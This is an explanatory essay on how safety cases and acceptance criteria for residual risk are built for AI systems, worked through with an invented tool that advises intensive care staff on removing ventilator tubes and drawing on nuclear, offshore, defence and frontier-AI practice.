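# Building Safety Cases for AI Systems and Communicating Residual Risk

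## What a safety case is and what residual risk means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies prepare them for nuclear plants, oil platforms, aircraft and self-driving cars. Since about 2024, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have adopted the idea for frontier models, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. The same method can be used for AI inside a product such as a medical device.

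Much of the common wording about safety cases comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, which has for many years asked for a safety case for the systems it buys. Its *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires argument and evidence that together convince a reader, in terms the reader can follow, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case can therefore cover a piece of software only in a particular operating context: its users, its setting, the tasks users give it and the limits they keep it within.

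In a safety case, a claim is a statement that the writer has to show is true, evidence is the facts on which the case rests, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that good test results are not enough to make a safety case, because the developer still has to explain why those results are sufficient. The safety case is also not quite the same as the document a regulator receives. The Ministry of Defence procedure *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) treats the case as a body of argument and evidence that starts when a project is still a concept and grows with it, and the report as a summary at one moment.

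The example here is an imaginary AI tool that advises whether a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. Intensive care staff put a tube into the windpipe of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. If they remove it too early, the patient may struggle for breath and need the tube again, but waiting too long exposes the patient to the risks of longer ventilation. The tool bases its advice on data such as the level of sedation and the ventilator settings, and a clinician makes the decision. It advises on 1,000 patients a year. A harmful error is advice to remove the tube from a patient who is not ready and is injured as a result. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

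### Hazard, risk and residual risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm. In the ventilator example, the hazard is the wrong advice itself, before anyone has been harmed. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, divides likelihood into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the ventilator tool, those are the number of patients it advises on, how often the advice is wrong, and how often a clinician spots the mistake or gets the tube back in before injury. So a hospital can reduce the risk without changing the software. Both the ministry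 and the standards bodies call risk a "combination" of likelihood and severity, but neither specifies how to combine them. Multiplying them is common, but it can give one death and a great many sore throats the same score, and few people would treat those alike.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all protective measures are in place. Suppose the hospital trains its staff on the tool and makes them run a breathing test before acting on its advice. Some wrong advice will still get through and harm some patients. ISO/IEC hold that every product has some residual risk, so they define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, where "tolerable" means what society currently accepts in the given context. A hospital can therefore truthfully say that the tool is acceptably safe and that it will eventually injure someone. Whether the tool meets the accepted level is a factual question,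 but choosing that level is a value judgment that someone has to make beforehand by setting an acceptance criterion.

ISO/IEC observe that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard. They advise standards writers to avoid the word where they can, for example by writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They explain "safe" as protection from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Any figure for residual risk is likewise limited to the hazards that somebody thought to look for.

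### From fixed rules to an argument

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year still governs the industry. Nobody may run a nuclear installation without a licence, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. The licence conditions that ONR enforces include having an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

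The Piper Alpha disaster led the offshore oil industry to adopt safety cases. On 6 July 1988, an explosion on the North Sea platform, operated by Occidental, set off a series of fires, and 167 men died. Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly, and Occidental had already been convicted over some of the faults they found. According to Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, energy secretary John Wakeham reported that the public inquiry under Lord Cullen had concluded that senior managers were too easily satisfied and that inspections focused too little on how the company managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, asked him to confirm that eight full-time field inspectors had covered 217 installations. Wakeham answered that the number of inspectors had doubled since 1980, to 60.

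Cullen's principal recommendation was that each operator should have to identify the hazards on its own platform and show how it would control them. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety management changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the earlier system as a set of rigid regulations that applied equally to all installations and were enforced by inspection. New regulations followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which took over as offshore regulator, reports in its review *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117)* (2020) that running an installation without an accepted safety case became an offence.

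If rule-makers miss a hazard, an operator under fixed rules can comply in full and still run a dangerous platform. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to look for that hazard. Buhl and colleagues also describe a different starting presumption, in which a system counts as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Safety cases suit a technology that changes faster than regulators can write rules for it, which is much of their appeal for AI.

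Fixed rules are quick to check and incorporate the lessons of past accidents. Cullen expected some detailed rules to stay. Wilkinson, a risk consultant who reviewed the engineer Nancy Leveson's critique of safety cases, points out that regulatory regimes commonly include both kinds of requirement.

It is hard to say whether safety cases prevent more accidents than fixed rules do. Paterson's *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* describes calls for the United States to replace its prescriptive approach with something closer to the British safety case regime after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing eleven workers. But disasters under fixed rules do not show that the alternative works. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly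 think they do. HSE found much the same when it surveyed operators, safety representatives and regulators working within the British offshore regime, the vast majority of whom called it the most effective way to control major hazards.

In *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (2024), Inge, Gardner and Brooking, who write from inside the defence ministry's procurement arm and its consultancies, complain that people too often add a safety case only after the product is finished. The writers may be consultants with little access to the product's design or operators. The result can be long documents about minor equipment, while accident investigators keep finding problems in complex systems that the safety case overlooked. ONR, which has a similar worry, merged two of its guides for inspectors into a simpler one in 2026. In *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*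 (2026), it described the change as part of returning safety cases to their original purpose as practical, operational documents.

### Why the conclusion can still be wrong

Suppose the tests of the ventilator tool were sound, the reviewers were competent and the argument is convincing. Does the developer *know* that the tool is acceptably safe?

In the ordinary sense of the word, someone can know that a safety claim is true without having ruled out error. Philosophers call this fallible knowledge, meaning a true belief reached by a reliable process, such as reading and understanding good test results. If the claim turns out to be false, nobody knew it. That condition is little help on the day of the decision, because equally good evidence can support a safety claim that holds and one that an accident will refute next year. A sound safety case therefore justifies confidence in a claim but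 cannot make it certain.

Unlike a mathematical proof, a safety argument can reason well from true premises and still reach a false conclusion. The argument for an AI system that advises clinicians has to generalize from a sample of patients to all patients, from last year to next year, and from test conditions to a busy ward at night. Each of these steps makes the conclusion likely but not certain. Formal proof can settle some questions about the code, but not how tired clinicians will respond to the system's advice.

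Engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them. For example, if a second hospital installs the tool, or a new shift starts using it without the training, the original tests are still sound, but the claim no longer follows from them.

### What AI adds to the doubt

Everything so far would also apply to a pump, but AI adds further difficulties. The first is that nobody specifies the rule a neural network uses to judge whether a patient is ready. In conventional software, an engineer specifies what the program must do, and a reviewer can trace the code back to that specification. With a neural network, the developer chooses the data, the training method and a target, and training produces the behaviour. The target is usually a stand-in for what the developer wants. For instance, a network trained to match clinicians' past decisions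 will also learn their mistakes.

The developer can inspect every weight in the network, and the clinician can see that sedation and ventilator mode are among the inputs, but neither can normally tell from this why the tool advised removing the tube from this patient tonight. When a metal part cracks, an investigator can find the crack and argue that a redesign removes the cause. The developer can seldom make that sort of argument about an opaque network, and so has to rely more on testing.

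A safety case also has to cover the system's range of use. The ventilator tool has a single job, but a version trained on patients in London might still misjudge patients in Tokyo, and every copy would repeat the error. A frontier model has no fixed job, and in the illustrative case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model for whatever they like. The developer of such a system has to make an argument that covers uses nobody has thought of yet.

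The system may also change without its owner's approval. Since 2006, an offshore operator has kept one safety case for the life of an installation, and must get HSE to accept any material change before making it. A hospital whose tool runs on another company's general-purpose model may have no comparable control, because the supplier can alter the model on its own timetable. Test results from the old version do not automatically hold for the new one.

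Feakins and colleagues think frontier developers have so far answered these difficulties in the wrong way. Most published work on safety cases for frontier AI, they argue, concentrates on the decision to release. The developer tests a finished model, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is therefore safe. Aerospace engineers would not accept this, because they base the case for an engine's safety on decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one step. Feakins and colleagues seem right that evidence should come from the whole design process. But an engine designer can draw on long experience of how design choices affect failure, and a developer training a neural network has far less.

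### Who takes part

Buhl and colleagues describe a basic sequence in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker acts on it. In practice, more people are involved.

| Party | Part in the safety case | Ventilator example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the system and supplies most of the argument and evidence | The company that sells the tool |
| Deploying organisation | Puts the system to use and answers for setting, training and monitoring | The hospital |
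| Independent assessor | Examines the case from outside the team that wrote it | An outside safety auditor |
| Regulator | Enforces the law and, in some industries, accepts or refuses the case | The medical device authority |
| Expert user | Acts on the system's output and may catch its errors | The intensive care clinician |
| Affected person | Bears the residual risk | The patient |

Inge and colleagues suggest dividing the work by splitting the argument into two halves, one that the system is "safe to operate" and the other that people in fact operate it safely. For the ventilator tool, the company would argue the first half and the hospital the second. Neither could argue the other's half well, because the company hasn't observed how staff work on the night shift and the hospital hasn't seen the training data. In the nuclear industry, ONR expects the dutyholder, the organisation with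 legal responsibility for the site, to write and own the whole case. It is less obvious who should do this when a hospital buys its AI from another organisation.

A single company often builds a frontier model, deploys it and decides whether its safety case is good enough, so the assessor's independence matters a great deal. The Ministry of Defence recognises two grades of independence. A contractor's own safety auditor need only be independent of the areas being audited, while the independent safety auditor must come from a separate organisation and works on the ministry's behalf.

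## Deciding what is claimed and how much risk is acceptable

Even a fully independent assessor can do little with a safety case that is unclear about which system it covers and how much harm it allows. The developer and the deploying organisation have to settle both before they collect evidence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls this stage risk planning. It includes defining the system's purpose, boundaries, operating environment and likely users, and the criteria for judging its risk.

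### Drawing the boundary

The system boundary separates what the safety case covers from what it takes for granted. The narrowest boundary for the ventilator tool contains only the software. The company could then argue that the advice is rarely wrong, but not that few patients come to harm, because harm also depends on what the staff do. Suppose the tool gave dangerous advice about 30 patients in a year and clinicians caught 24 of the mistakes in time. The software would have made 30 errors, but a system that includes the staff would have injured 6 patients.

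Patients care about the injuries, so the hospital should draw the wider boundary. It must then also show, among other things, that staff keep catching mistakes on night shifts and after months of getting used to the tool. The hospital should write down what the case assumes about anything outside the boundary. If the bedside monitors that supply the tool's data are outside, for example, the case assumes their readings are accurate.

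According to Ziosi and colleagues, there is no standard way to list the components an AI system depends on, or to record who is responsible where one supplier's part meets another's. Frontier models make this harder, because a company that adapts one for its own product is both a user and a developer of the model.

The operating context needs the same care. The hospital might limit the tool to adults in its own intensive care unit. It also has to consider unintended but foreseeable uses, such as a doctor consulting the tool about a child, or a nurse skipping the required breathing test on a busy night. The company could block use on children in the software, but the hospital would have to show that skipped tests are rare or count the resulting injuries. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their AI systems.

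### Wording the top claim

The top claim is the overall statement that everything else in the safety case supports. "The model is safe" is a poor one, because it names no harm, no users and no limit, so hardly any test result could count against it. For the ventilator tool, a claim that a reviewer could refute might read:

> When trained staff in this hospital's intensive care unit use version 1.0 of the tool for adult patients, and run a breathing test before removing a tube, at most 6 in every 1,000 patients are injured because the tube came out too early.

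A tool that advised leaving every tube in place would still satisfy this claim, but patients would stay on ventilators for days longer than they needed to. The hospital therefore needs a second claim, for instance that patients spend no longer on the ventilator, on average, than they did before the tool was introduced.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests wording for general-purpose models: the likelihood of cybercriminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A developer would have to add the model version, the safeguards in operation, who has access and the period covered. Such a claim is much harder to check than the one about the ventilator tool because there is no ward of patients to count, but a reviewer can at least ask for the estimate and challenge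 it.

### Absolute limits

The simplest acceptance criterion is a fixed number. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and gives indicative figures for a person's chance of dying in a year. A risk is unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". Below 1 in a million, HSE treats a risk as broadly acceptable for either group and would not usually ask for further action. Some industries use far smaller numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

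A fixed limit rests on the idea that everyone has a right to some minimum protection, however much other people would gain from the activity. It also gives the developer a target that does not depend on test results.

HSE acknowledges that fixed limits can push assessors towards worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality. It also says the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, a British construction worker's annual risk of death was about 1 in 21,000, well inside the limit. HSE sometimes acts even when the average risk is low. In the mid to late 1990s, gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, but HSE took enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants by avoiding the cost of simple safety checks. HSE calls its figures guidelines that people should interpret with common sense.

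The public limit is hard to apply to the ventilator example, because care without the tool could already exceed it. Suppose that clinicians working without the tool make 6 harmful errors per 1,000 patients, and that one in twenty of those errors is fatal. They would cause about one death per 3,300 patients, about three times the 1-in-10,000 limit, but closing intensive care would put patients in much greater danger. HSE's limit is for people who bear a risk for the benefit of society at large, whereas ventilator patients bear it for their own treatment.

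### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law relies heavily on a different test, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes its definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner may refuse a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. HSE also quotes a judgment that cost should count for less as the risk increases.

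ALARP is therefore stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that, for £60,000 a year, a second clinician could check all the tool's advice and prevent two injuries that the hospital values at £20,000 each. The check costs 1.5 times its benefit, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the hospital would probably have to introduce it under ALARP. If the check cost £2 million a year, or 50 times its benefit, the hospital could refuse.

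No formula determines when disproportion becomes gross. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards, mentioned a suggested upper ratio of 10. Its two questions for operators, "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?", were more useful. A developer of almost any AI system could benefit from answering both.

Koessler and colleagues cite critics who complain that ALARP is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. The vagueness matters most for new technology. Inspectors usually decide whether a risk is ALARP by comparing the operator's precautions with accepted good practice, and where none exists, HSE expects the operator to work from first principles. Two frontier developers could easily do that and reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard.

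Used alone, ALARP would also permit a very dangerous activity if every further precaution cost too much. HSE therefore combines the tests. It rules out risks above the fixed limit in all but exceptional circumstances, and applies ALARP to risks in the tolerable region below it.

### No worse than the baseline

European transport regulation uses a principle called GAMAB, from its French initials, which requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. The ventilator example follows it. Clinicians alone make 6 harmful errors per 1,000 patients, so the hospital sets its acceptance criterion at no more than 6 per 1,000 when clinicians use the tool. With 1,000 patients a year, that allows 6 injuries annually. The right comparison is between clinicians with the tool and clinicians without it, because the tool never acts alone. Showing from test results that the tool meets the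 criterion is a separate, statistical problem.

This criterion is easy to explain to a patient, and the hospital does not have to put a price on an injury. But it allows as much harm as existing practice causes. If clinicians make 6 harmful errors a year because the unit is short of staff, the tool is allowed to make 6 as well. The baseline may also be wrong. If the true rate were 4, a tool that only just met the criterion would injure 2 more patients a year than clinicians alone, and the paperwork would not show it.

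Baselines also change. Suppose better training brings the clinicians' rate down to 4 next year. A tool that the hospital adopted because it was no worse than clinicians should then have to meet the new figure, and the hospital would do well to decide this before it signs a contract that the company will want to defend. ALARP is also useful here, since a tool that causes 6 injuries is not good enough if a cheap change would prevent half of them.

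### Severity and unequal risk

The criterion of 6 per 1,000 counts all injuries equally. Suppose five of the clinicians' six harmful errors put the patient briefly back on the ventilator and one causes brain damage. With the tool there are only five harmful errors, but three cause brain damage. Few people would want the tool, even though it meets the criterion.

The hospital could give each brain injury a weight, *w*, relative to a short spell back on the ventilator. The clinicians then score 5 + *w* and the tool scores 2 + 3*w*, so the tool is worse whenever *w* is above 1.5. People who disagree about whether brain damage is 10 or 1,000 times as bad can still agree to reject the tool. When the comparison is closer, the answer depends on the weight, and it may be simpler to set a second limit, such as no more than one lasting injury per 1,000 patients. However, rarer injuries take many more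 patients to measure.

An average can also hide unequal risk between groups. In the following invented figures, half of the 1,000 patients are under 70.

| Harmful errors per year | 500 patients under 70 | 500 patients aged 70 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Tool used for everyone | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Tool used only for patients under 70 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Using the tool for everyone prevents one injury overall, but older patients fare worse than before. If the hospital requires the tool to be no worse within each group, the tool fails. But rejecting it would mean 6 injuries instead of 5, which is a real objection to that rule. Here the hospital can avoid the dilemma by narrowing the operating context to patients under 70, which gives the best result of the three options. This won't always be possible. If clinicians were already doing worse with older patients,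 a rule of "no worse within each group" would allow that gap to remain, whereas an equal limit for both groups would require the tool to do better than the clinicians.

Other fields often set stricter criteria for people who are more vulnerable or have less say. Koessler and colleagues note that American oil and gas facilities must meet tighter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. The Ministry of Defence (2013) allows one criterion for trained personnel who work directly with a system and a stricter one for the general public. For AI, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the risks particularly acute for groups that are already minoritised, including Black and minority ethnic people. A hospital that checked its results only by age could therefore miss differences between ethnic groups.

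### Added risk over what is already available

Developers of frontier models often ask how much risk a model adds to what people can already do, which they call marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes first estimating how each step of a harmful scenario would go without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert opinion, and then estimating the difference the models make. This method is harder to apply to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those have no baseline.

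One argument for counting only added risk is that withholding one more model protects hardly anyone if a criminal can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, makes this argument but acknowledges that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

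The choice of baseline can decide whether a model's risk is judged acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. Comparison with the latest models is the most worrying because small increases in risk can compound. If a developer may release any model that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk from the one before, ten successive models could each use the full allowance and pass, and the risk would then be about 2.6 times what it was at the start.

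*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing models as the only baseline for this reason, especially for downloadable models, which the developer cannot withdraw once people have copies. A baseline fixed at a date before the models existed would prevent the drift, but it would become harder to estimate every year as fewer people remember how anyone did these things without AI.

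### Capability thresholds

Frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to adding safeguards or stopping. A developer might set one at the point where a model can give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Developers use these thresholds as a stand-in for residual risk because they can test what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the chance of an attack. However, the thresholds leave out how likely anyone is to misuse the model and how much harm would follow.

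A capability threshold used as a stand-in for risk may be too strict if attackers have no access to the model or if society's defences have improved, and too lax if a lesser capability is enough to cause harm. It is also a poor guide to harms that do not show up in a model's performance, such as damage to fundamental rights.

The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the ability it covers. One developer's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, places a model in the critical tier if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. Read literally, this excludes a model that makes an attack much easier but isn't strictly necessary for it. It might also exclude the second of two equally dangerous models, because the first has already shifted the baseline.

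Koessler and colleagues propose that developers derive capability thresholds from risk limits. The developer first decides how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. It then maps how a model's capabilities could lead to that harm and sets the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the capability threshold, but anyone could ask what level of risk it was meant to represent. Setting the limit in advance also gives the developer less room to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

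They raise serious objections to their own proposal. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the estimates depend heavily on modelling and expert judgment. A developer that must stay under a limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Until the estimates improve, they would therefore let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them. That seems sensible, though it leaves the developer a good deal of discretion.

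Progress since then has been slow. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found in January that nobody had published an authoritative set that everyone accepts. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed practical thresholds for unacceptable biological and chemical risk as a research topic. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

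### Is "acceptably safe" a statement of fact?

Choosing the figure of 6 is a value judgment. Some philosophers of safety hold that once somebody has made that judgment, "acceptably safe" is a purely descriptive claim, like an engineer's report that a lift cable has the required strength.

It helps to separate the judgment about how much risk is acceptable from the factual claim about how much risk the tool poses. A patients' group could then consider 6 injuries far too many and still agree that the tool causes no more than 6. A company that misses the target would also find it harder to argue afterwards that the target was too strict.

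But the view depends on a criterion that settles every question of value in advance, and real criteria seldom do. Someone still has to decide whether a sore throat counts as an injury, and how confident the hospital must be that the true rate is below 6. Under ALARP the view fails altogether, because the assessor has to make a value judgment each time they decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. The wording is also a problem, because a patient who hears that a tool is "acceptably safe" will reasonably take this as advice to accept it. It is clearer to put the number in the top claim and record separately who judged it acceptable and why.

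### Who should decide

Developers know their systems best, but they profit from a higher limit on acceptable risk. The Ministry of Defence has each project's safety committee set the limit, which works when the ministry is answerable for the equipment. For frontier models, whose risks fall on people who never agreed to them, Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Regulators may know less than the developer about a model's abilities, though they can have better intelligence about who might misuse it. Legislation may leave the level open, as the EU's AI Act does by requiring that the residual risk of high-risk systems be "judged to be acceptable".

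Governments have decided how much risk is acceptable before. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based its criteria for such accidents on studies of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers judged the risk to be barely tolerable after improvements. The limit therefore came from a political decision about a real place, and voters could hold the politicians responsible for it.

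Nothing comparable exists in Britain for frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 18 November 2026) identifies ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and its AI Security Institute, which tests models, is not a regulator. For now, a developer writing a safety case in Britain has to define acceptable harm itself.

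If no authority has set a limit on injuries from removing a tube too early, the hospital in the ventilator example is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It could ask a committee of clinicians, managers and former intensive care patients to approve the limit of 6 per 1,000 and any separate limits for severe injuries and for older patients. The company should supply the committee with estimates but should not have a vote.

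## Finding the hazards and reducing the risks

The hospital now has a limit of 6 injuries per 1,000 patients, but it does not yet know what could cause those injuries. If its staff write down what comes to mind, they will find the hazards somebody was already worried about and may miss others. Frontier developers seem to work in roughly this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method. Older industries have several systematic methods for finding hazards.

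### Methods for finding hazards

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, identifies ways a system could depart from what its designers intended. A team from several disciplines divides the system into elements and lists the attributes of each, such as the flow through a pipe. The team then combines every attribute with short guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "early". *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains that these guidewords make the brainstorming systematic.

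For the ventilator tool, one attribute would be the sedative dose in the patient's data. "No" means the dose is missing, "less" means someone entered it too low, and "late" means it is hours out of date. The team asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow. If the recorded dose is too low, for instance, the tool may treat a heavily sedated patient as nearly awake.

The work grows quickly, since 20 attributes and 8 guidewords make 160 deviations to discuss. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns of this, and also that the results depend greatly on the analysts and how they work together. A deeper difficulty is that HAZOP assumes harm comes from departures from the intended design or operation, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) states. A neural network has no specified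 steps to depart from, so the team can apply the guidewords only to the data going in and the advice coming out. HAZOP can also miss harm from a tool that works as intended, such as when clinicians gradually stop making their own assessments.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, along with the causes, the effects and any existing controls. This is a good way to identify failures such as a frozen monitor or a screen that shows the wrong patient. But Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* points out that FMEA considers only faults. A neural network can misjudge a patient even when every part of the system is working. The analysts can enter "gives wrong advice" as a failure of the whole network, but that hardly helps them find out when the network will give wrong advice.

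System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks at how people and machines control one another, so it can find hazards that arise when no part has failed. It has four stages:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They map who or what controls what. Here the tool advises the clinician, the clinician treats the patient, and the monitors send information back.
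3. They ask how each instruction or action could be unsafe: because it is missing, because someone gives it when they should not, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. They work out what could bring each of those situations about.

For example, the tool might fail to advise removing the tube when a patient is ready, or advise it when a patient is not. It might also give the advice before the breathing test, or leave it on the screen after the patient has got worse. A team that thought only about the accuracy of the advice could easily overlook the last problem.

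Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in a service. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own judgment in hindsight and concerns the reliability of a service. STPA also treats the network as a single component. Analysts can use it to show that premature advice is dangerous, but they need testing to find out how often the tool gives such advice and to which patients.

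Threat modelling starts from someone who wants to cause harm or get round the rules. Analysts ask what that person's goal is, what access they have and what steps they would take. An intruder might alter the data from the bedside monitors. A doctor who needs a free bed might enter a lower sedative dose to get the advice they want. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* suggests MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack tactics against AI systems, as one starting point.

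The list of possible attackers and aims is far longer for a frontier model. Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and look less systematically at the tools it can use and the setting it works in. Yet a model that writes malicious code is more dangerous if it can run the code on the open internet. Records of past incidents are of limited help, because many depend on voluntary reports and attackers change their methods when a developer blocks one.

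The hospital could sensibly use STPA for the ward, HAZOP for the data feeds and FMEA for the equipment, with a separate threat model for tampering. It would still need to test the network on many kinds of patient to find errors that these methods can't predict.

### Scoring likelihood and severity

To prioritise a long list of hazards, many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each axis typically has between 3 and 8 bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high.

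The bands can put hazards in the wrong order. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted a set of bands from Britain's National Health Service. A harm that adds 4 to 15 days to a hospital stay has medium severity. A frequency from 1 to just under 10 per 1,000 is medium, and the next band up is high. Here are two invented hazards:

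| Hazard | Patients affected per 1,000 | Extra days each | Total extra days | Frequency band | Severity band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 15 | 135 | Medium | Medium |
| B | 12 | 4 | 48 | High | Medium |

Patients lose almost three times as many days to hazard A as to hazard B. But both are in the same severity band and B is in the higher frequency band, so any risk matrix that rates them differently will rank B above A.

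*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such errors can be common. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 percent. The results can be worse than random when the more severe hazards are rarer.

A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose frequency and severity are each scored from 0 to 1, scores above 0.5 count as high, and the two scores always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.40 is low on both scales, so the matrix rates it low. Its risk, which is frequency multiplied by severity, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a smaller risk than every low one, so ranking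 them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix. It is plausible that severity falls as frequency rises, because safety work tends to make the worst accidents rare.

Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can carry to test whether a risk matrix would rank risks in the wrong order. The matrix's low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix ranked the real infections correctly. The researchers found a wrong ranking only after adding invented data points that fitted the same trend. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

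In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. He also objects to the scores in FMEA, where analysts multiply ratings from 1 to 10 even though a rating of 4 need not mean twice as much as a rating of 2. Quantitative methods are surely right for the ventilator tool, because the hospital can count patients. For a frontier model, the numbers may be little more than guesses, but a reviewer can still challenge a numerical range more easily than the word "medium".

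Both approaches handle very rare catastrophes poorly. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix meeting three modest consistency conditions must give its lowest rating to everything in the bottom likelihood band, however severe. Multiplying likelihood by severity can lead to the opposite extreme because, as Feakins and colleagues note, even a negligible chance of human extinction makes the risk infinite if extinction counts as infinitely severe. They use the ALARP test instead.

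### Which measures come first

Some ways of reducing a risk are much more dependable than others. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, by Britain's national standards body, BSI, discusses the main risk standard for medical devices. It ranks inherently safe design first, then protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and finally warnings, instructions and training. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the same order for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act and calls for design measures "in as far as technically feasible".

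Safe design can mean removing a hazard or changing how the product works. Blocking the tool's use on children would remove the hazard of wrong advice about them. For adults, the company could avoid much of the danger by having the tool recommend only a breathing test, never the removal of the tube. A wrong recommendation would then usually lead to a failed test rather than an injury. If that were not feasible, the company could add a safeguard that hides the advice until staff enter a recent test result. A label reminding staff to do the test would be the last resort.

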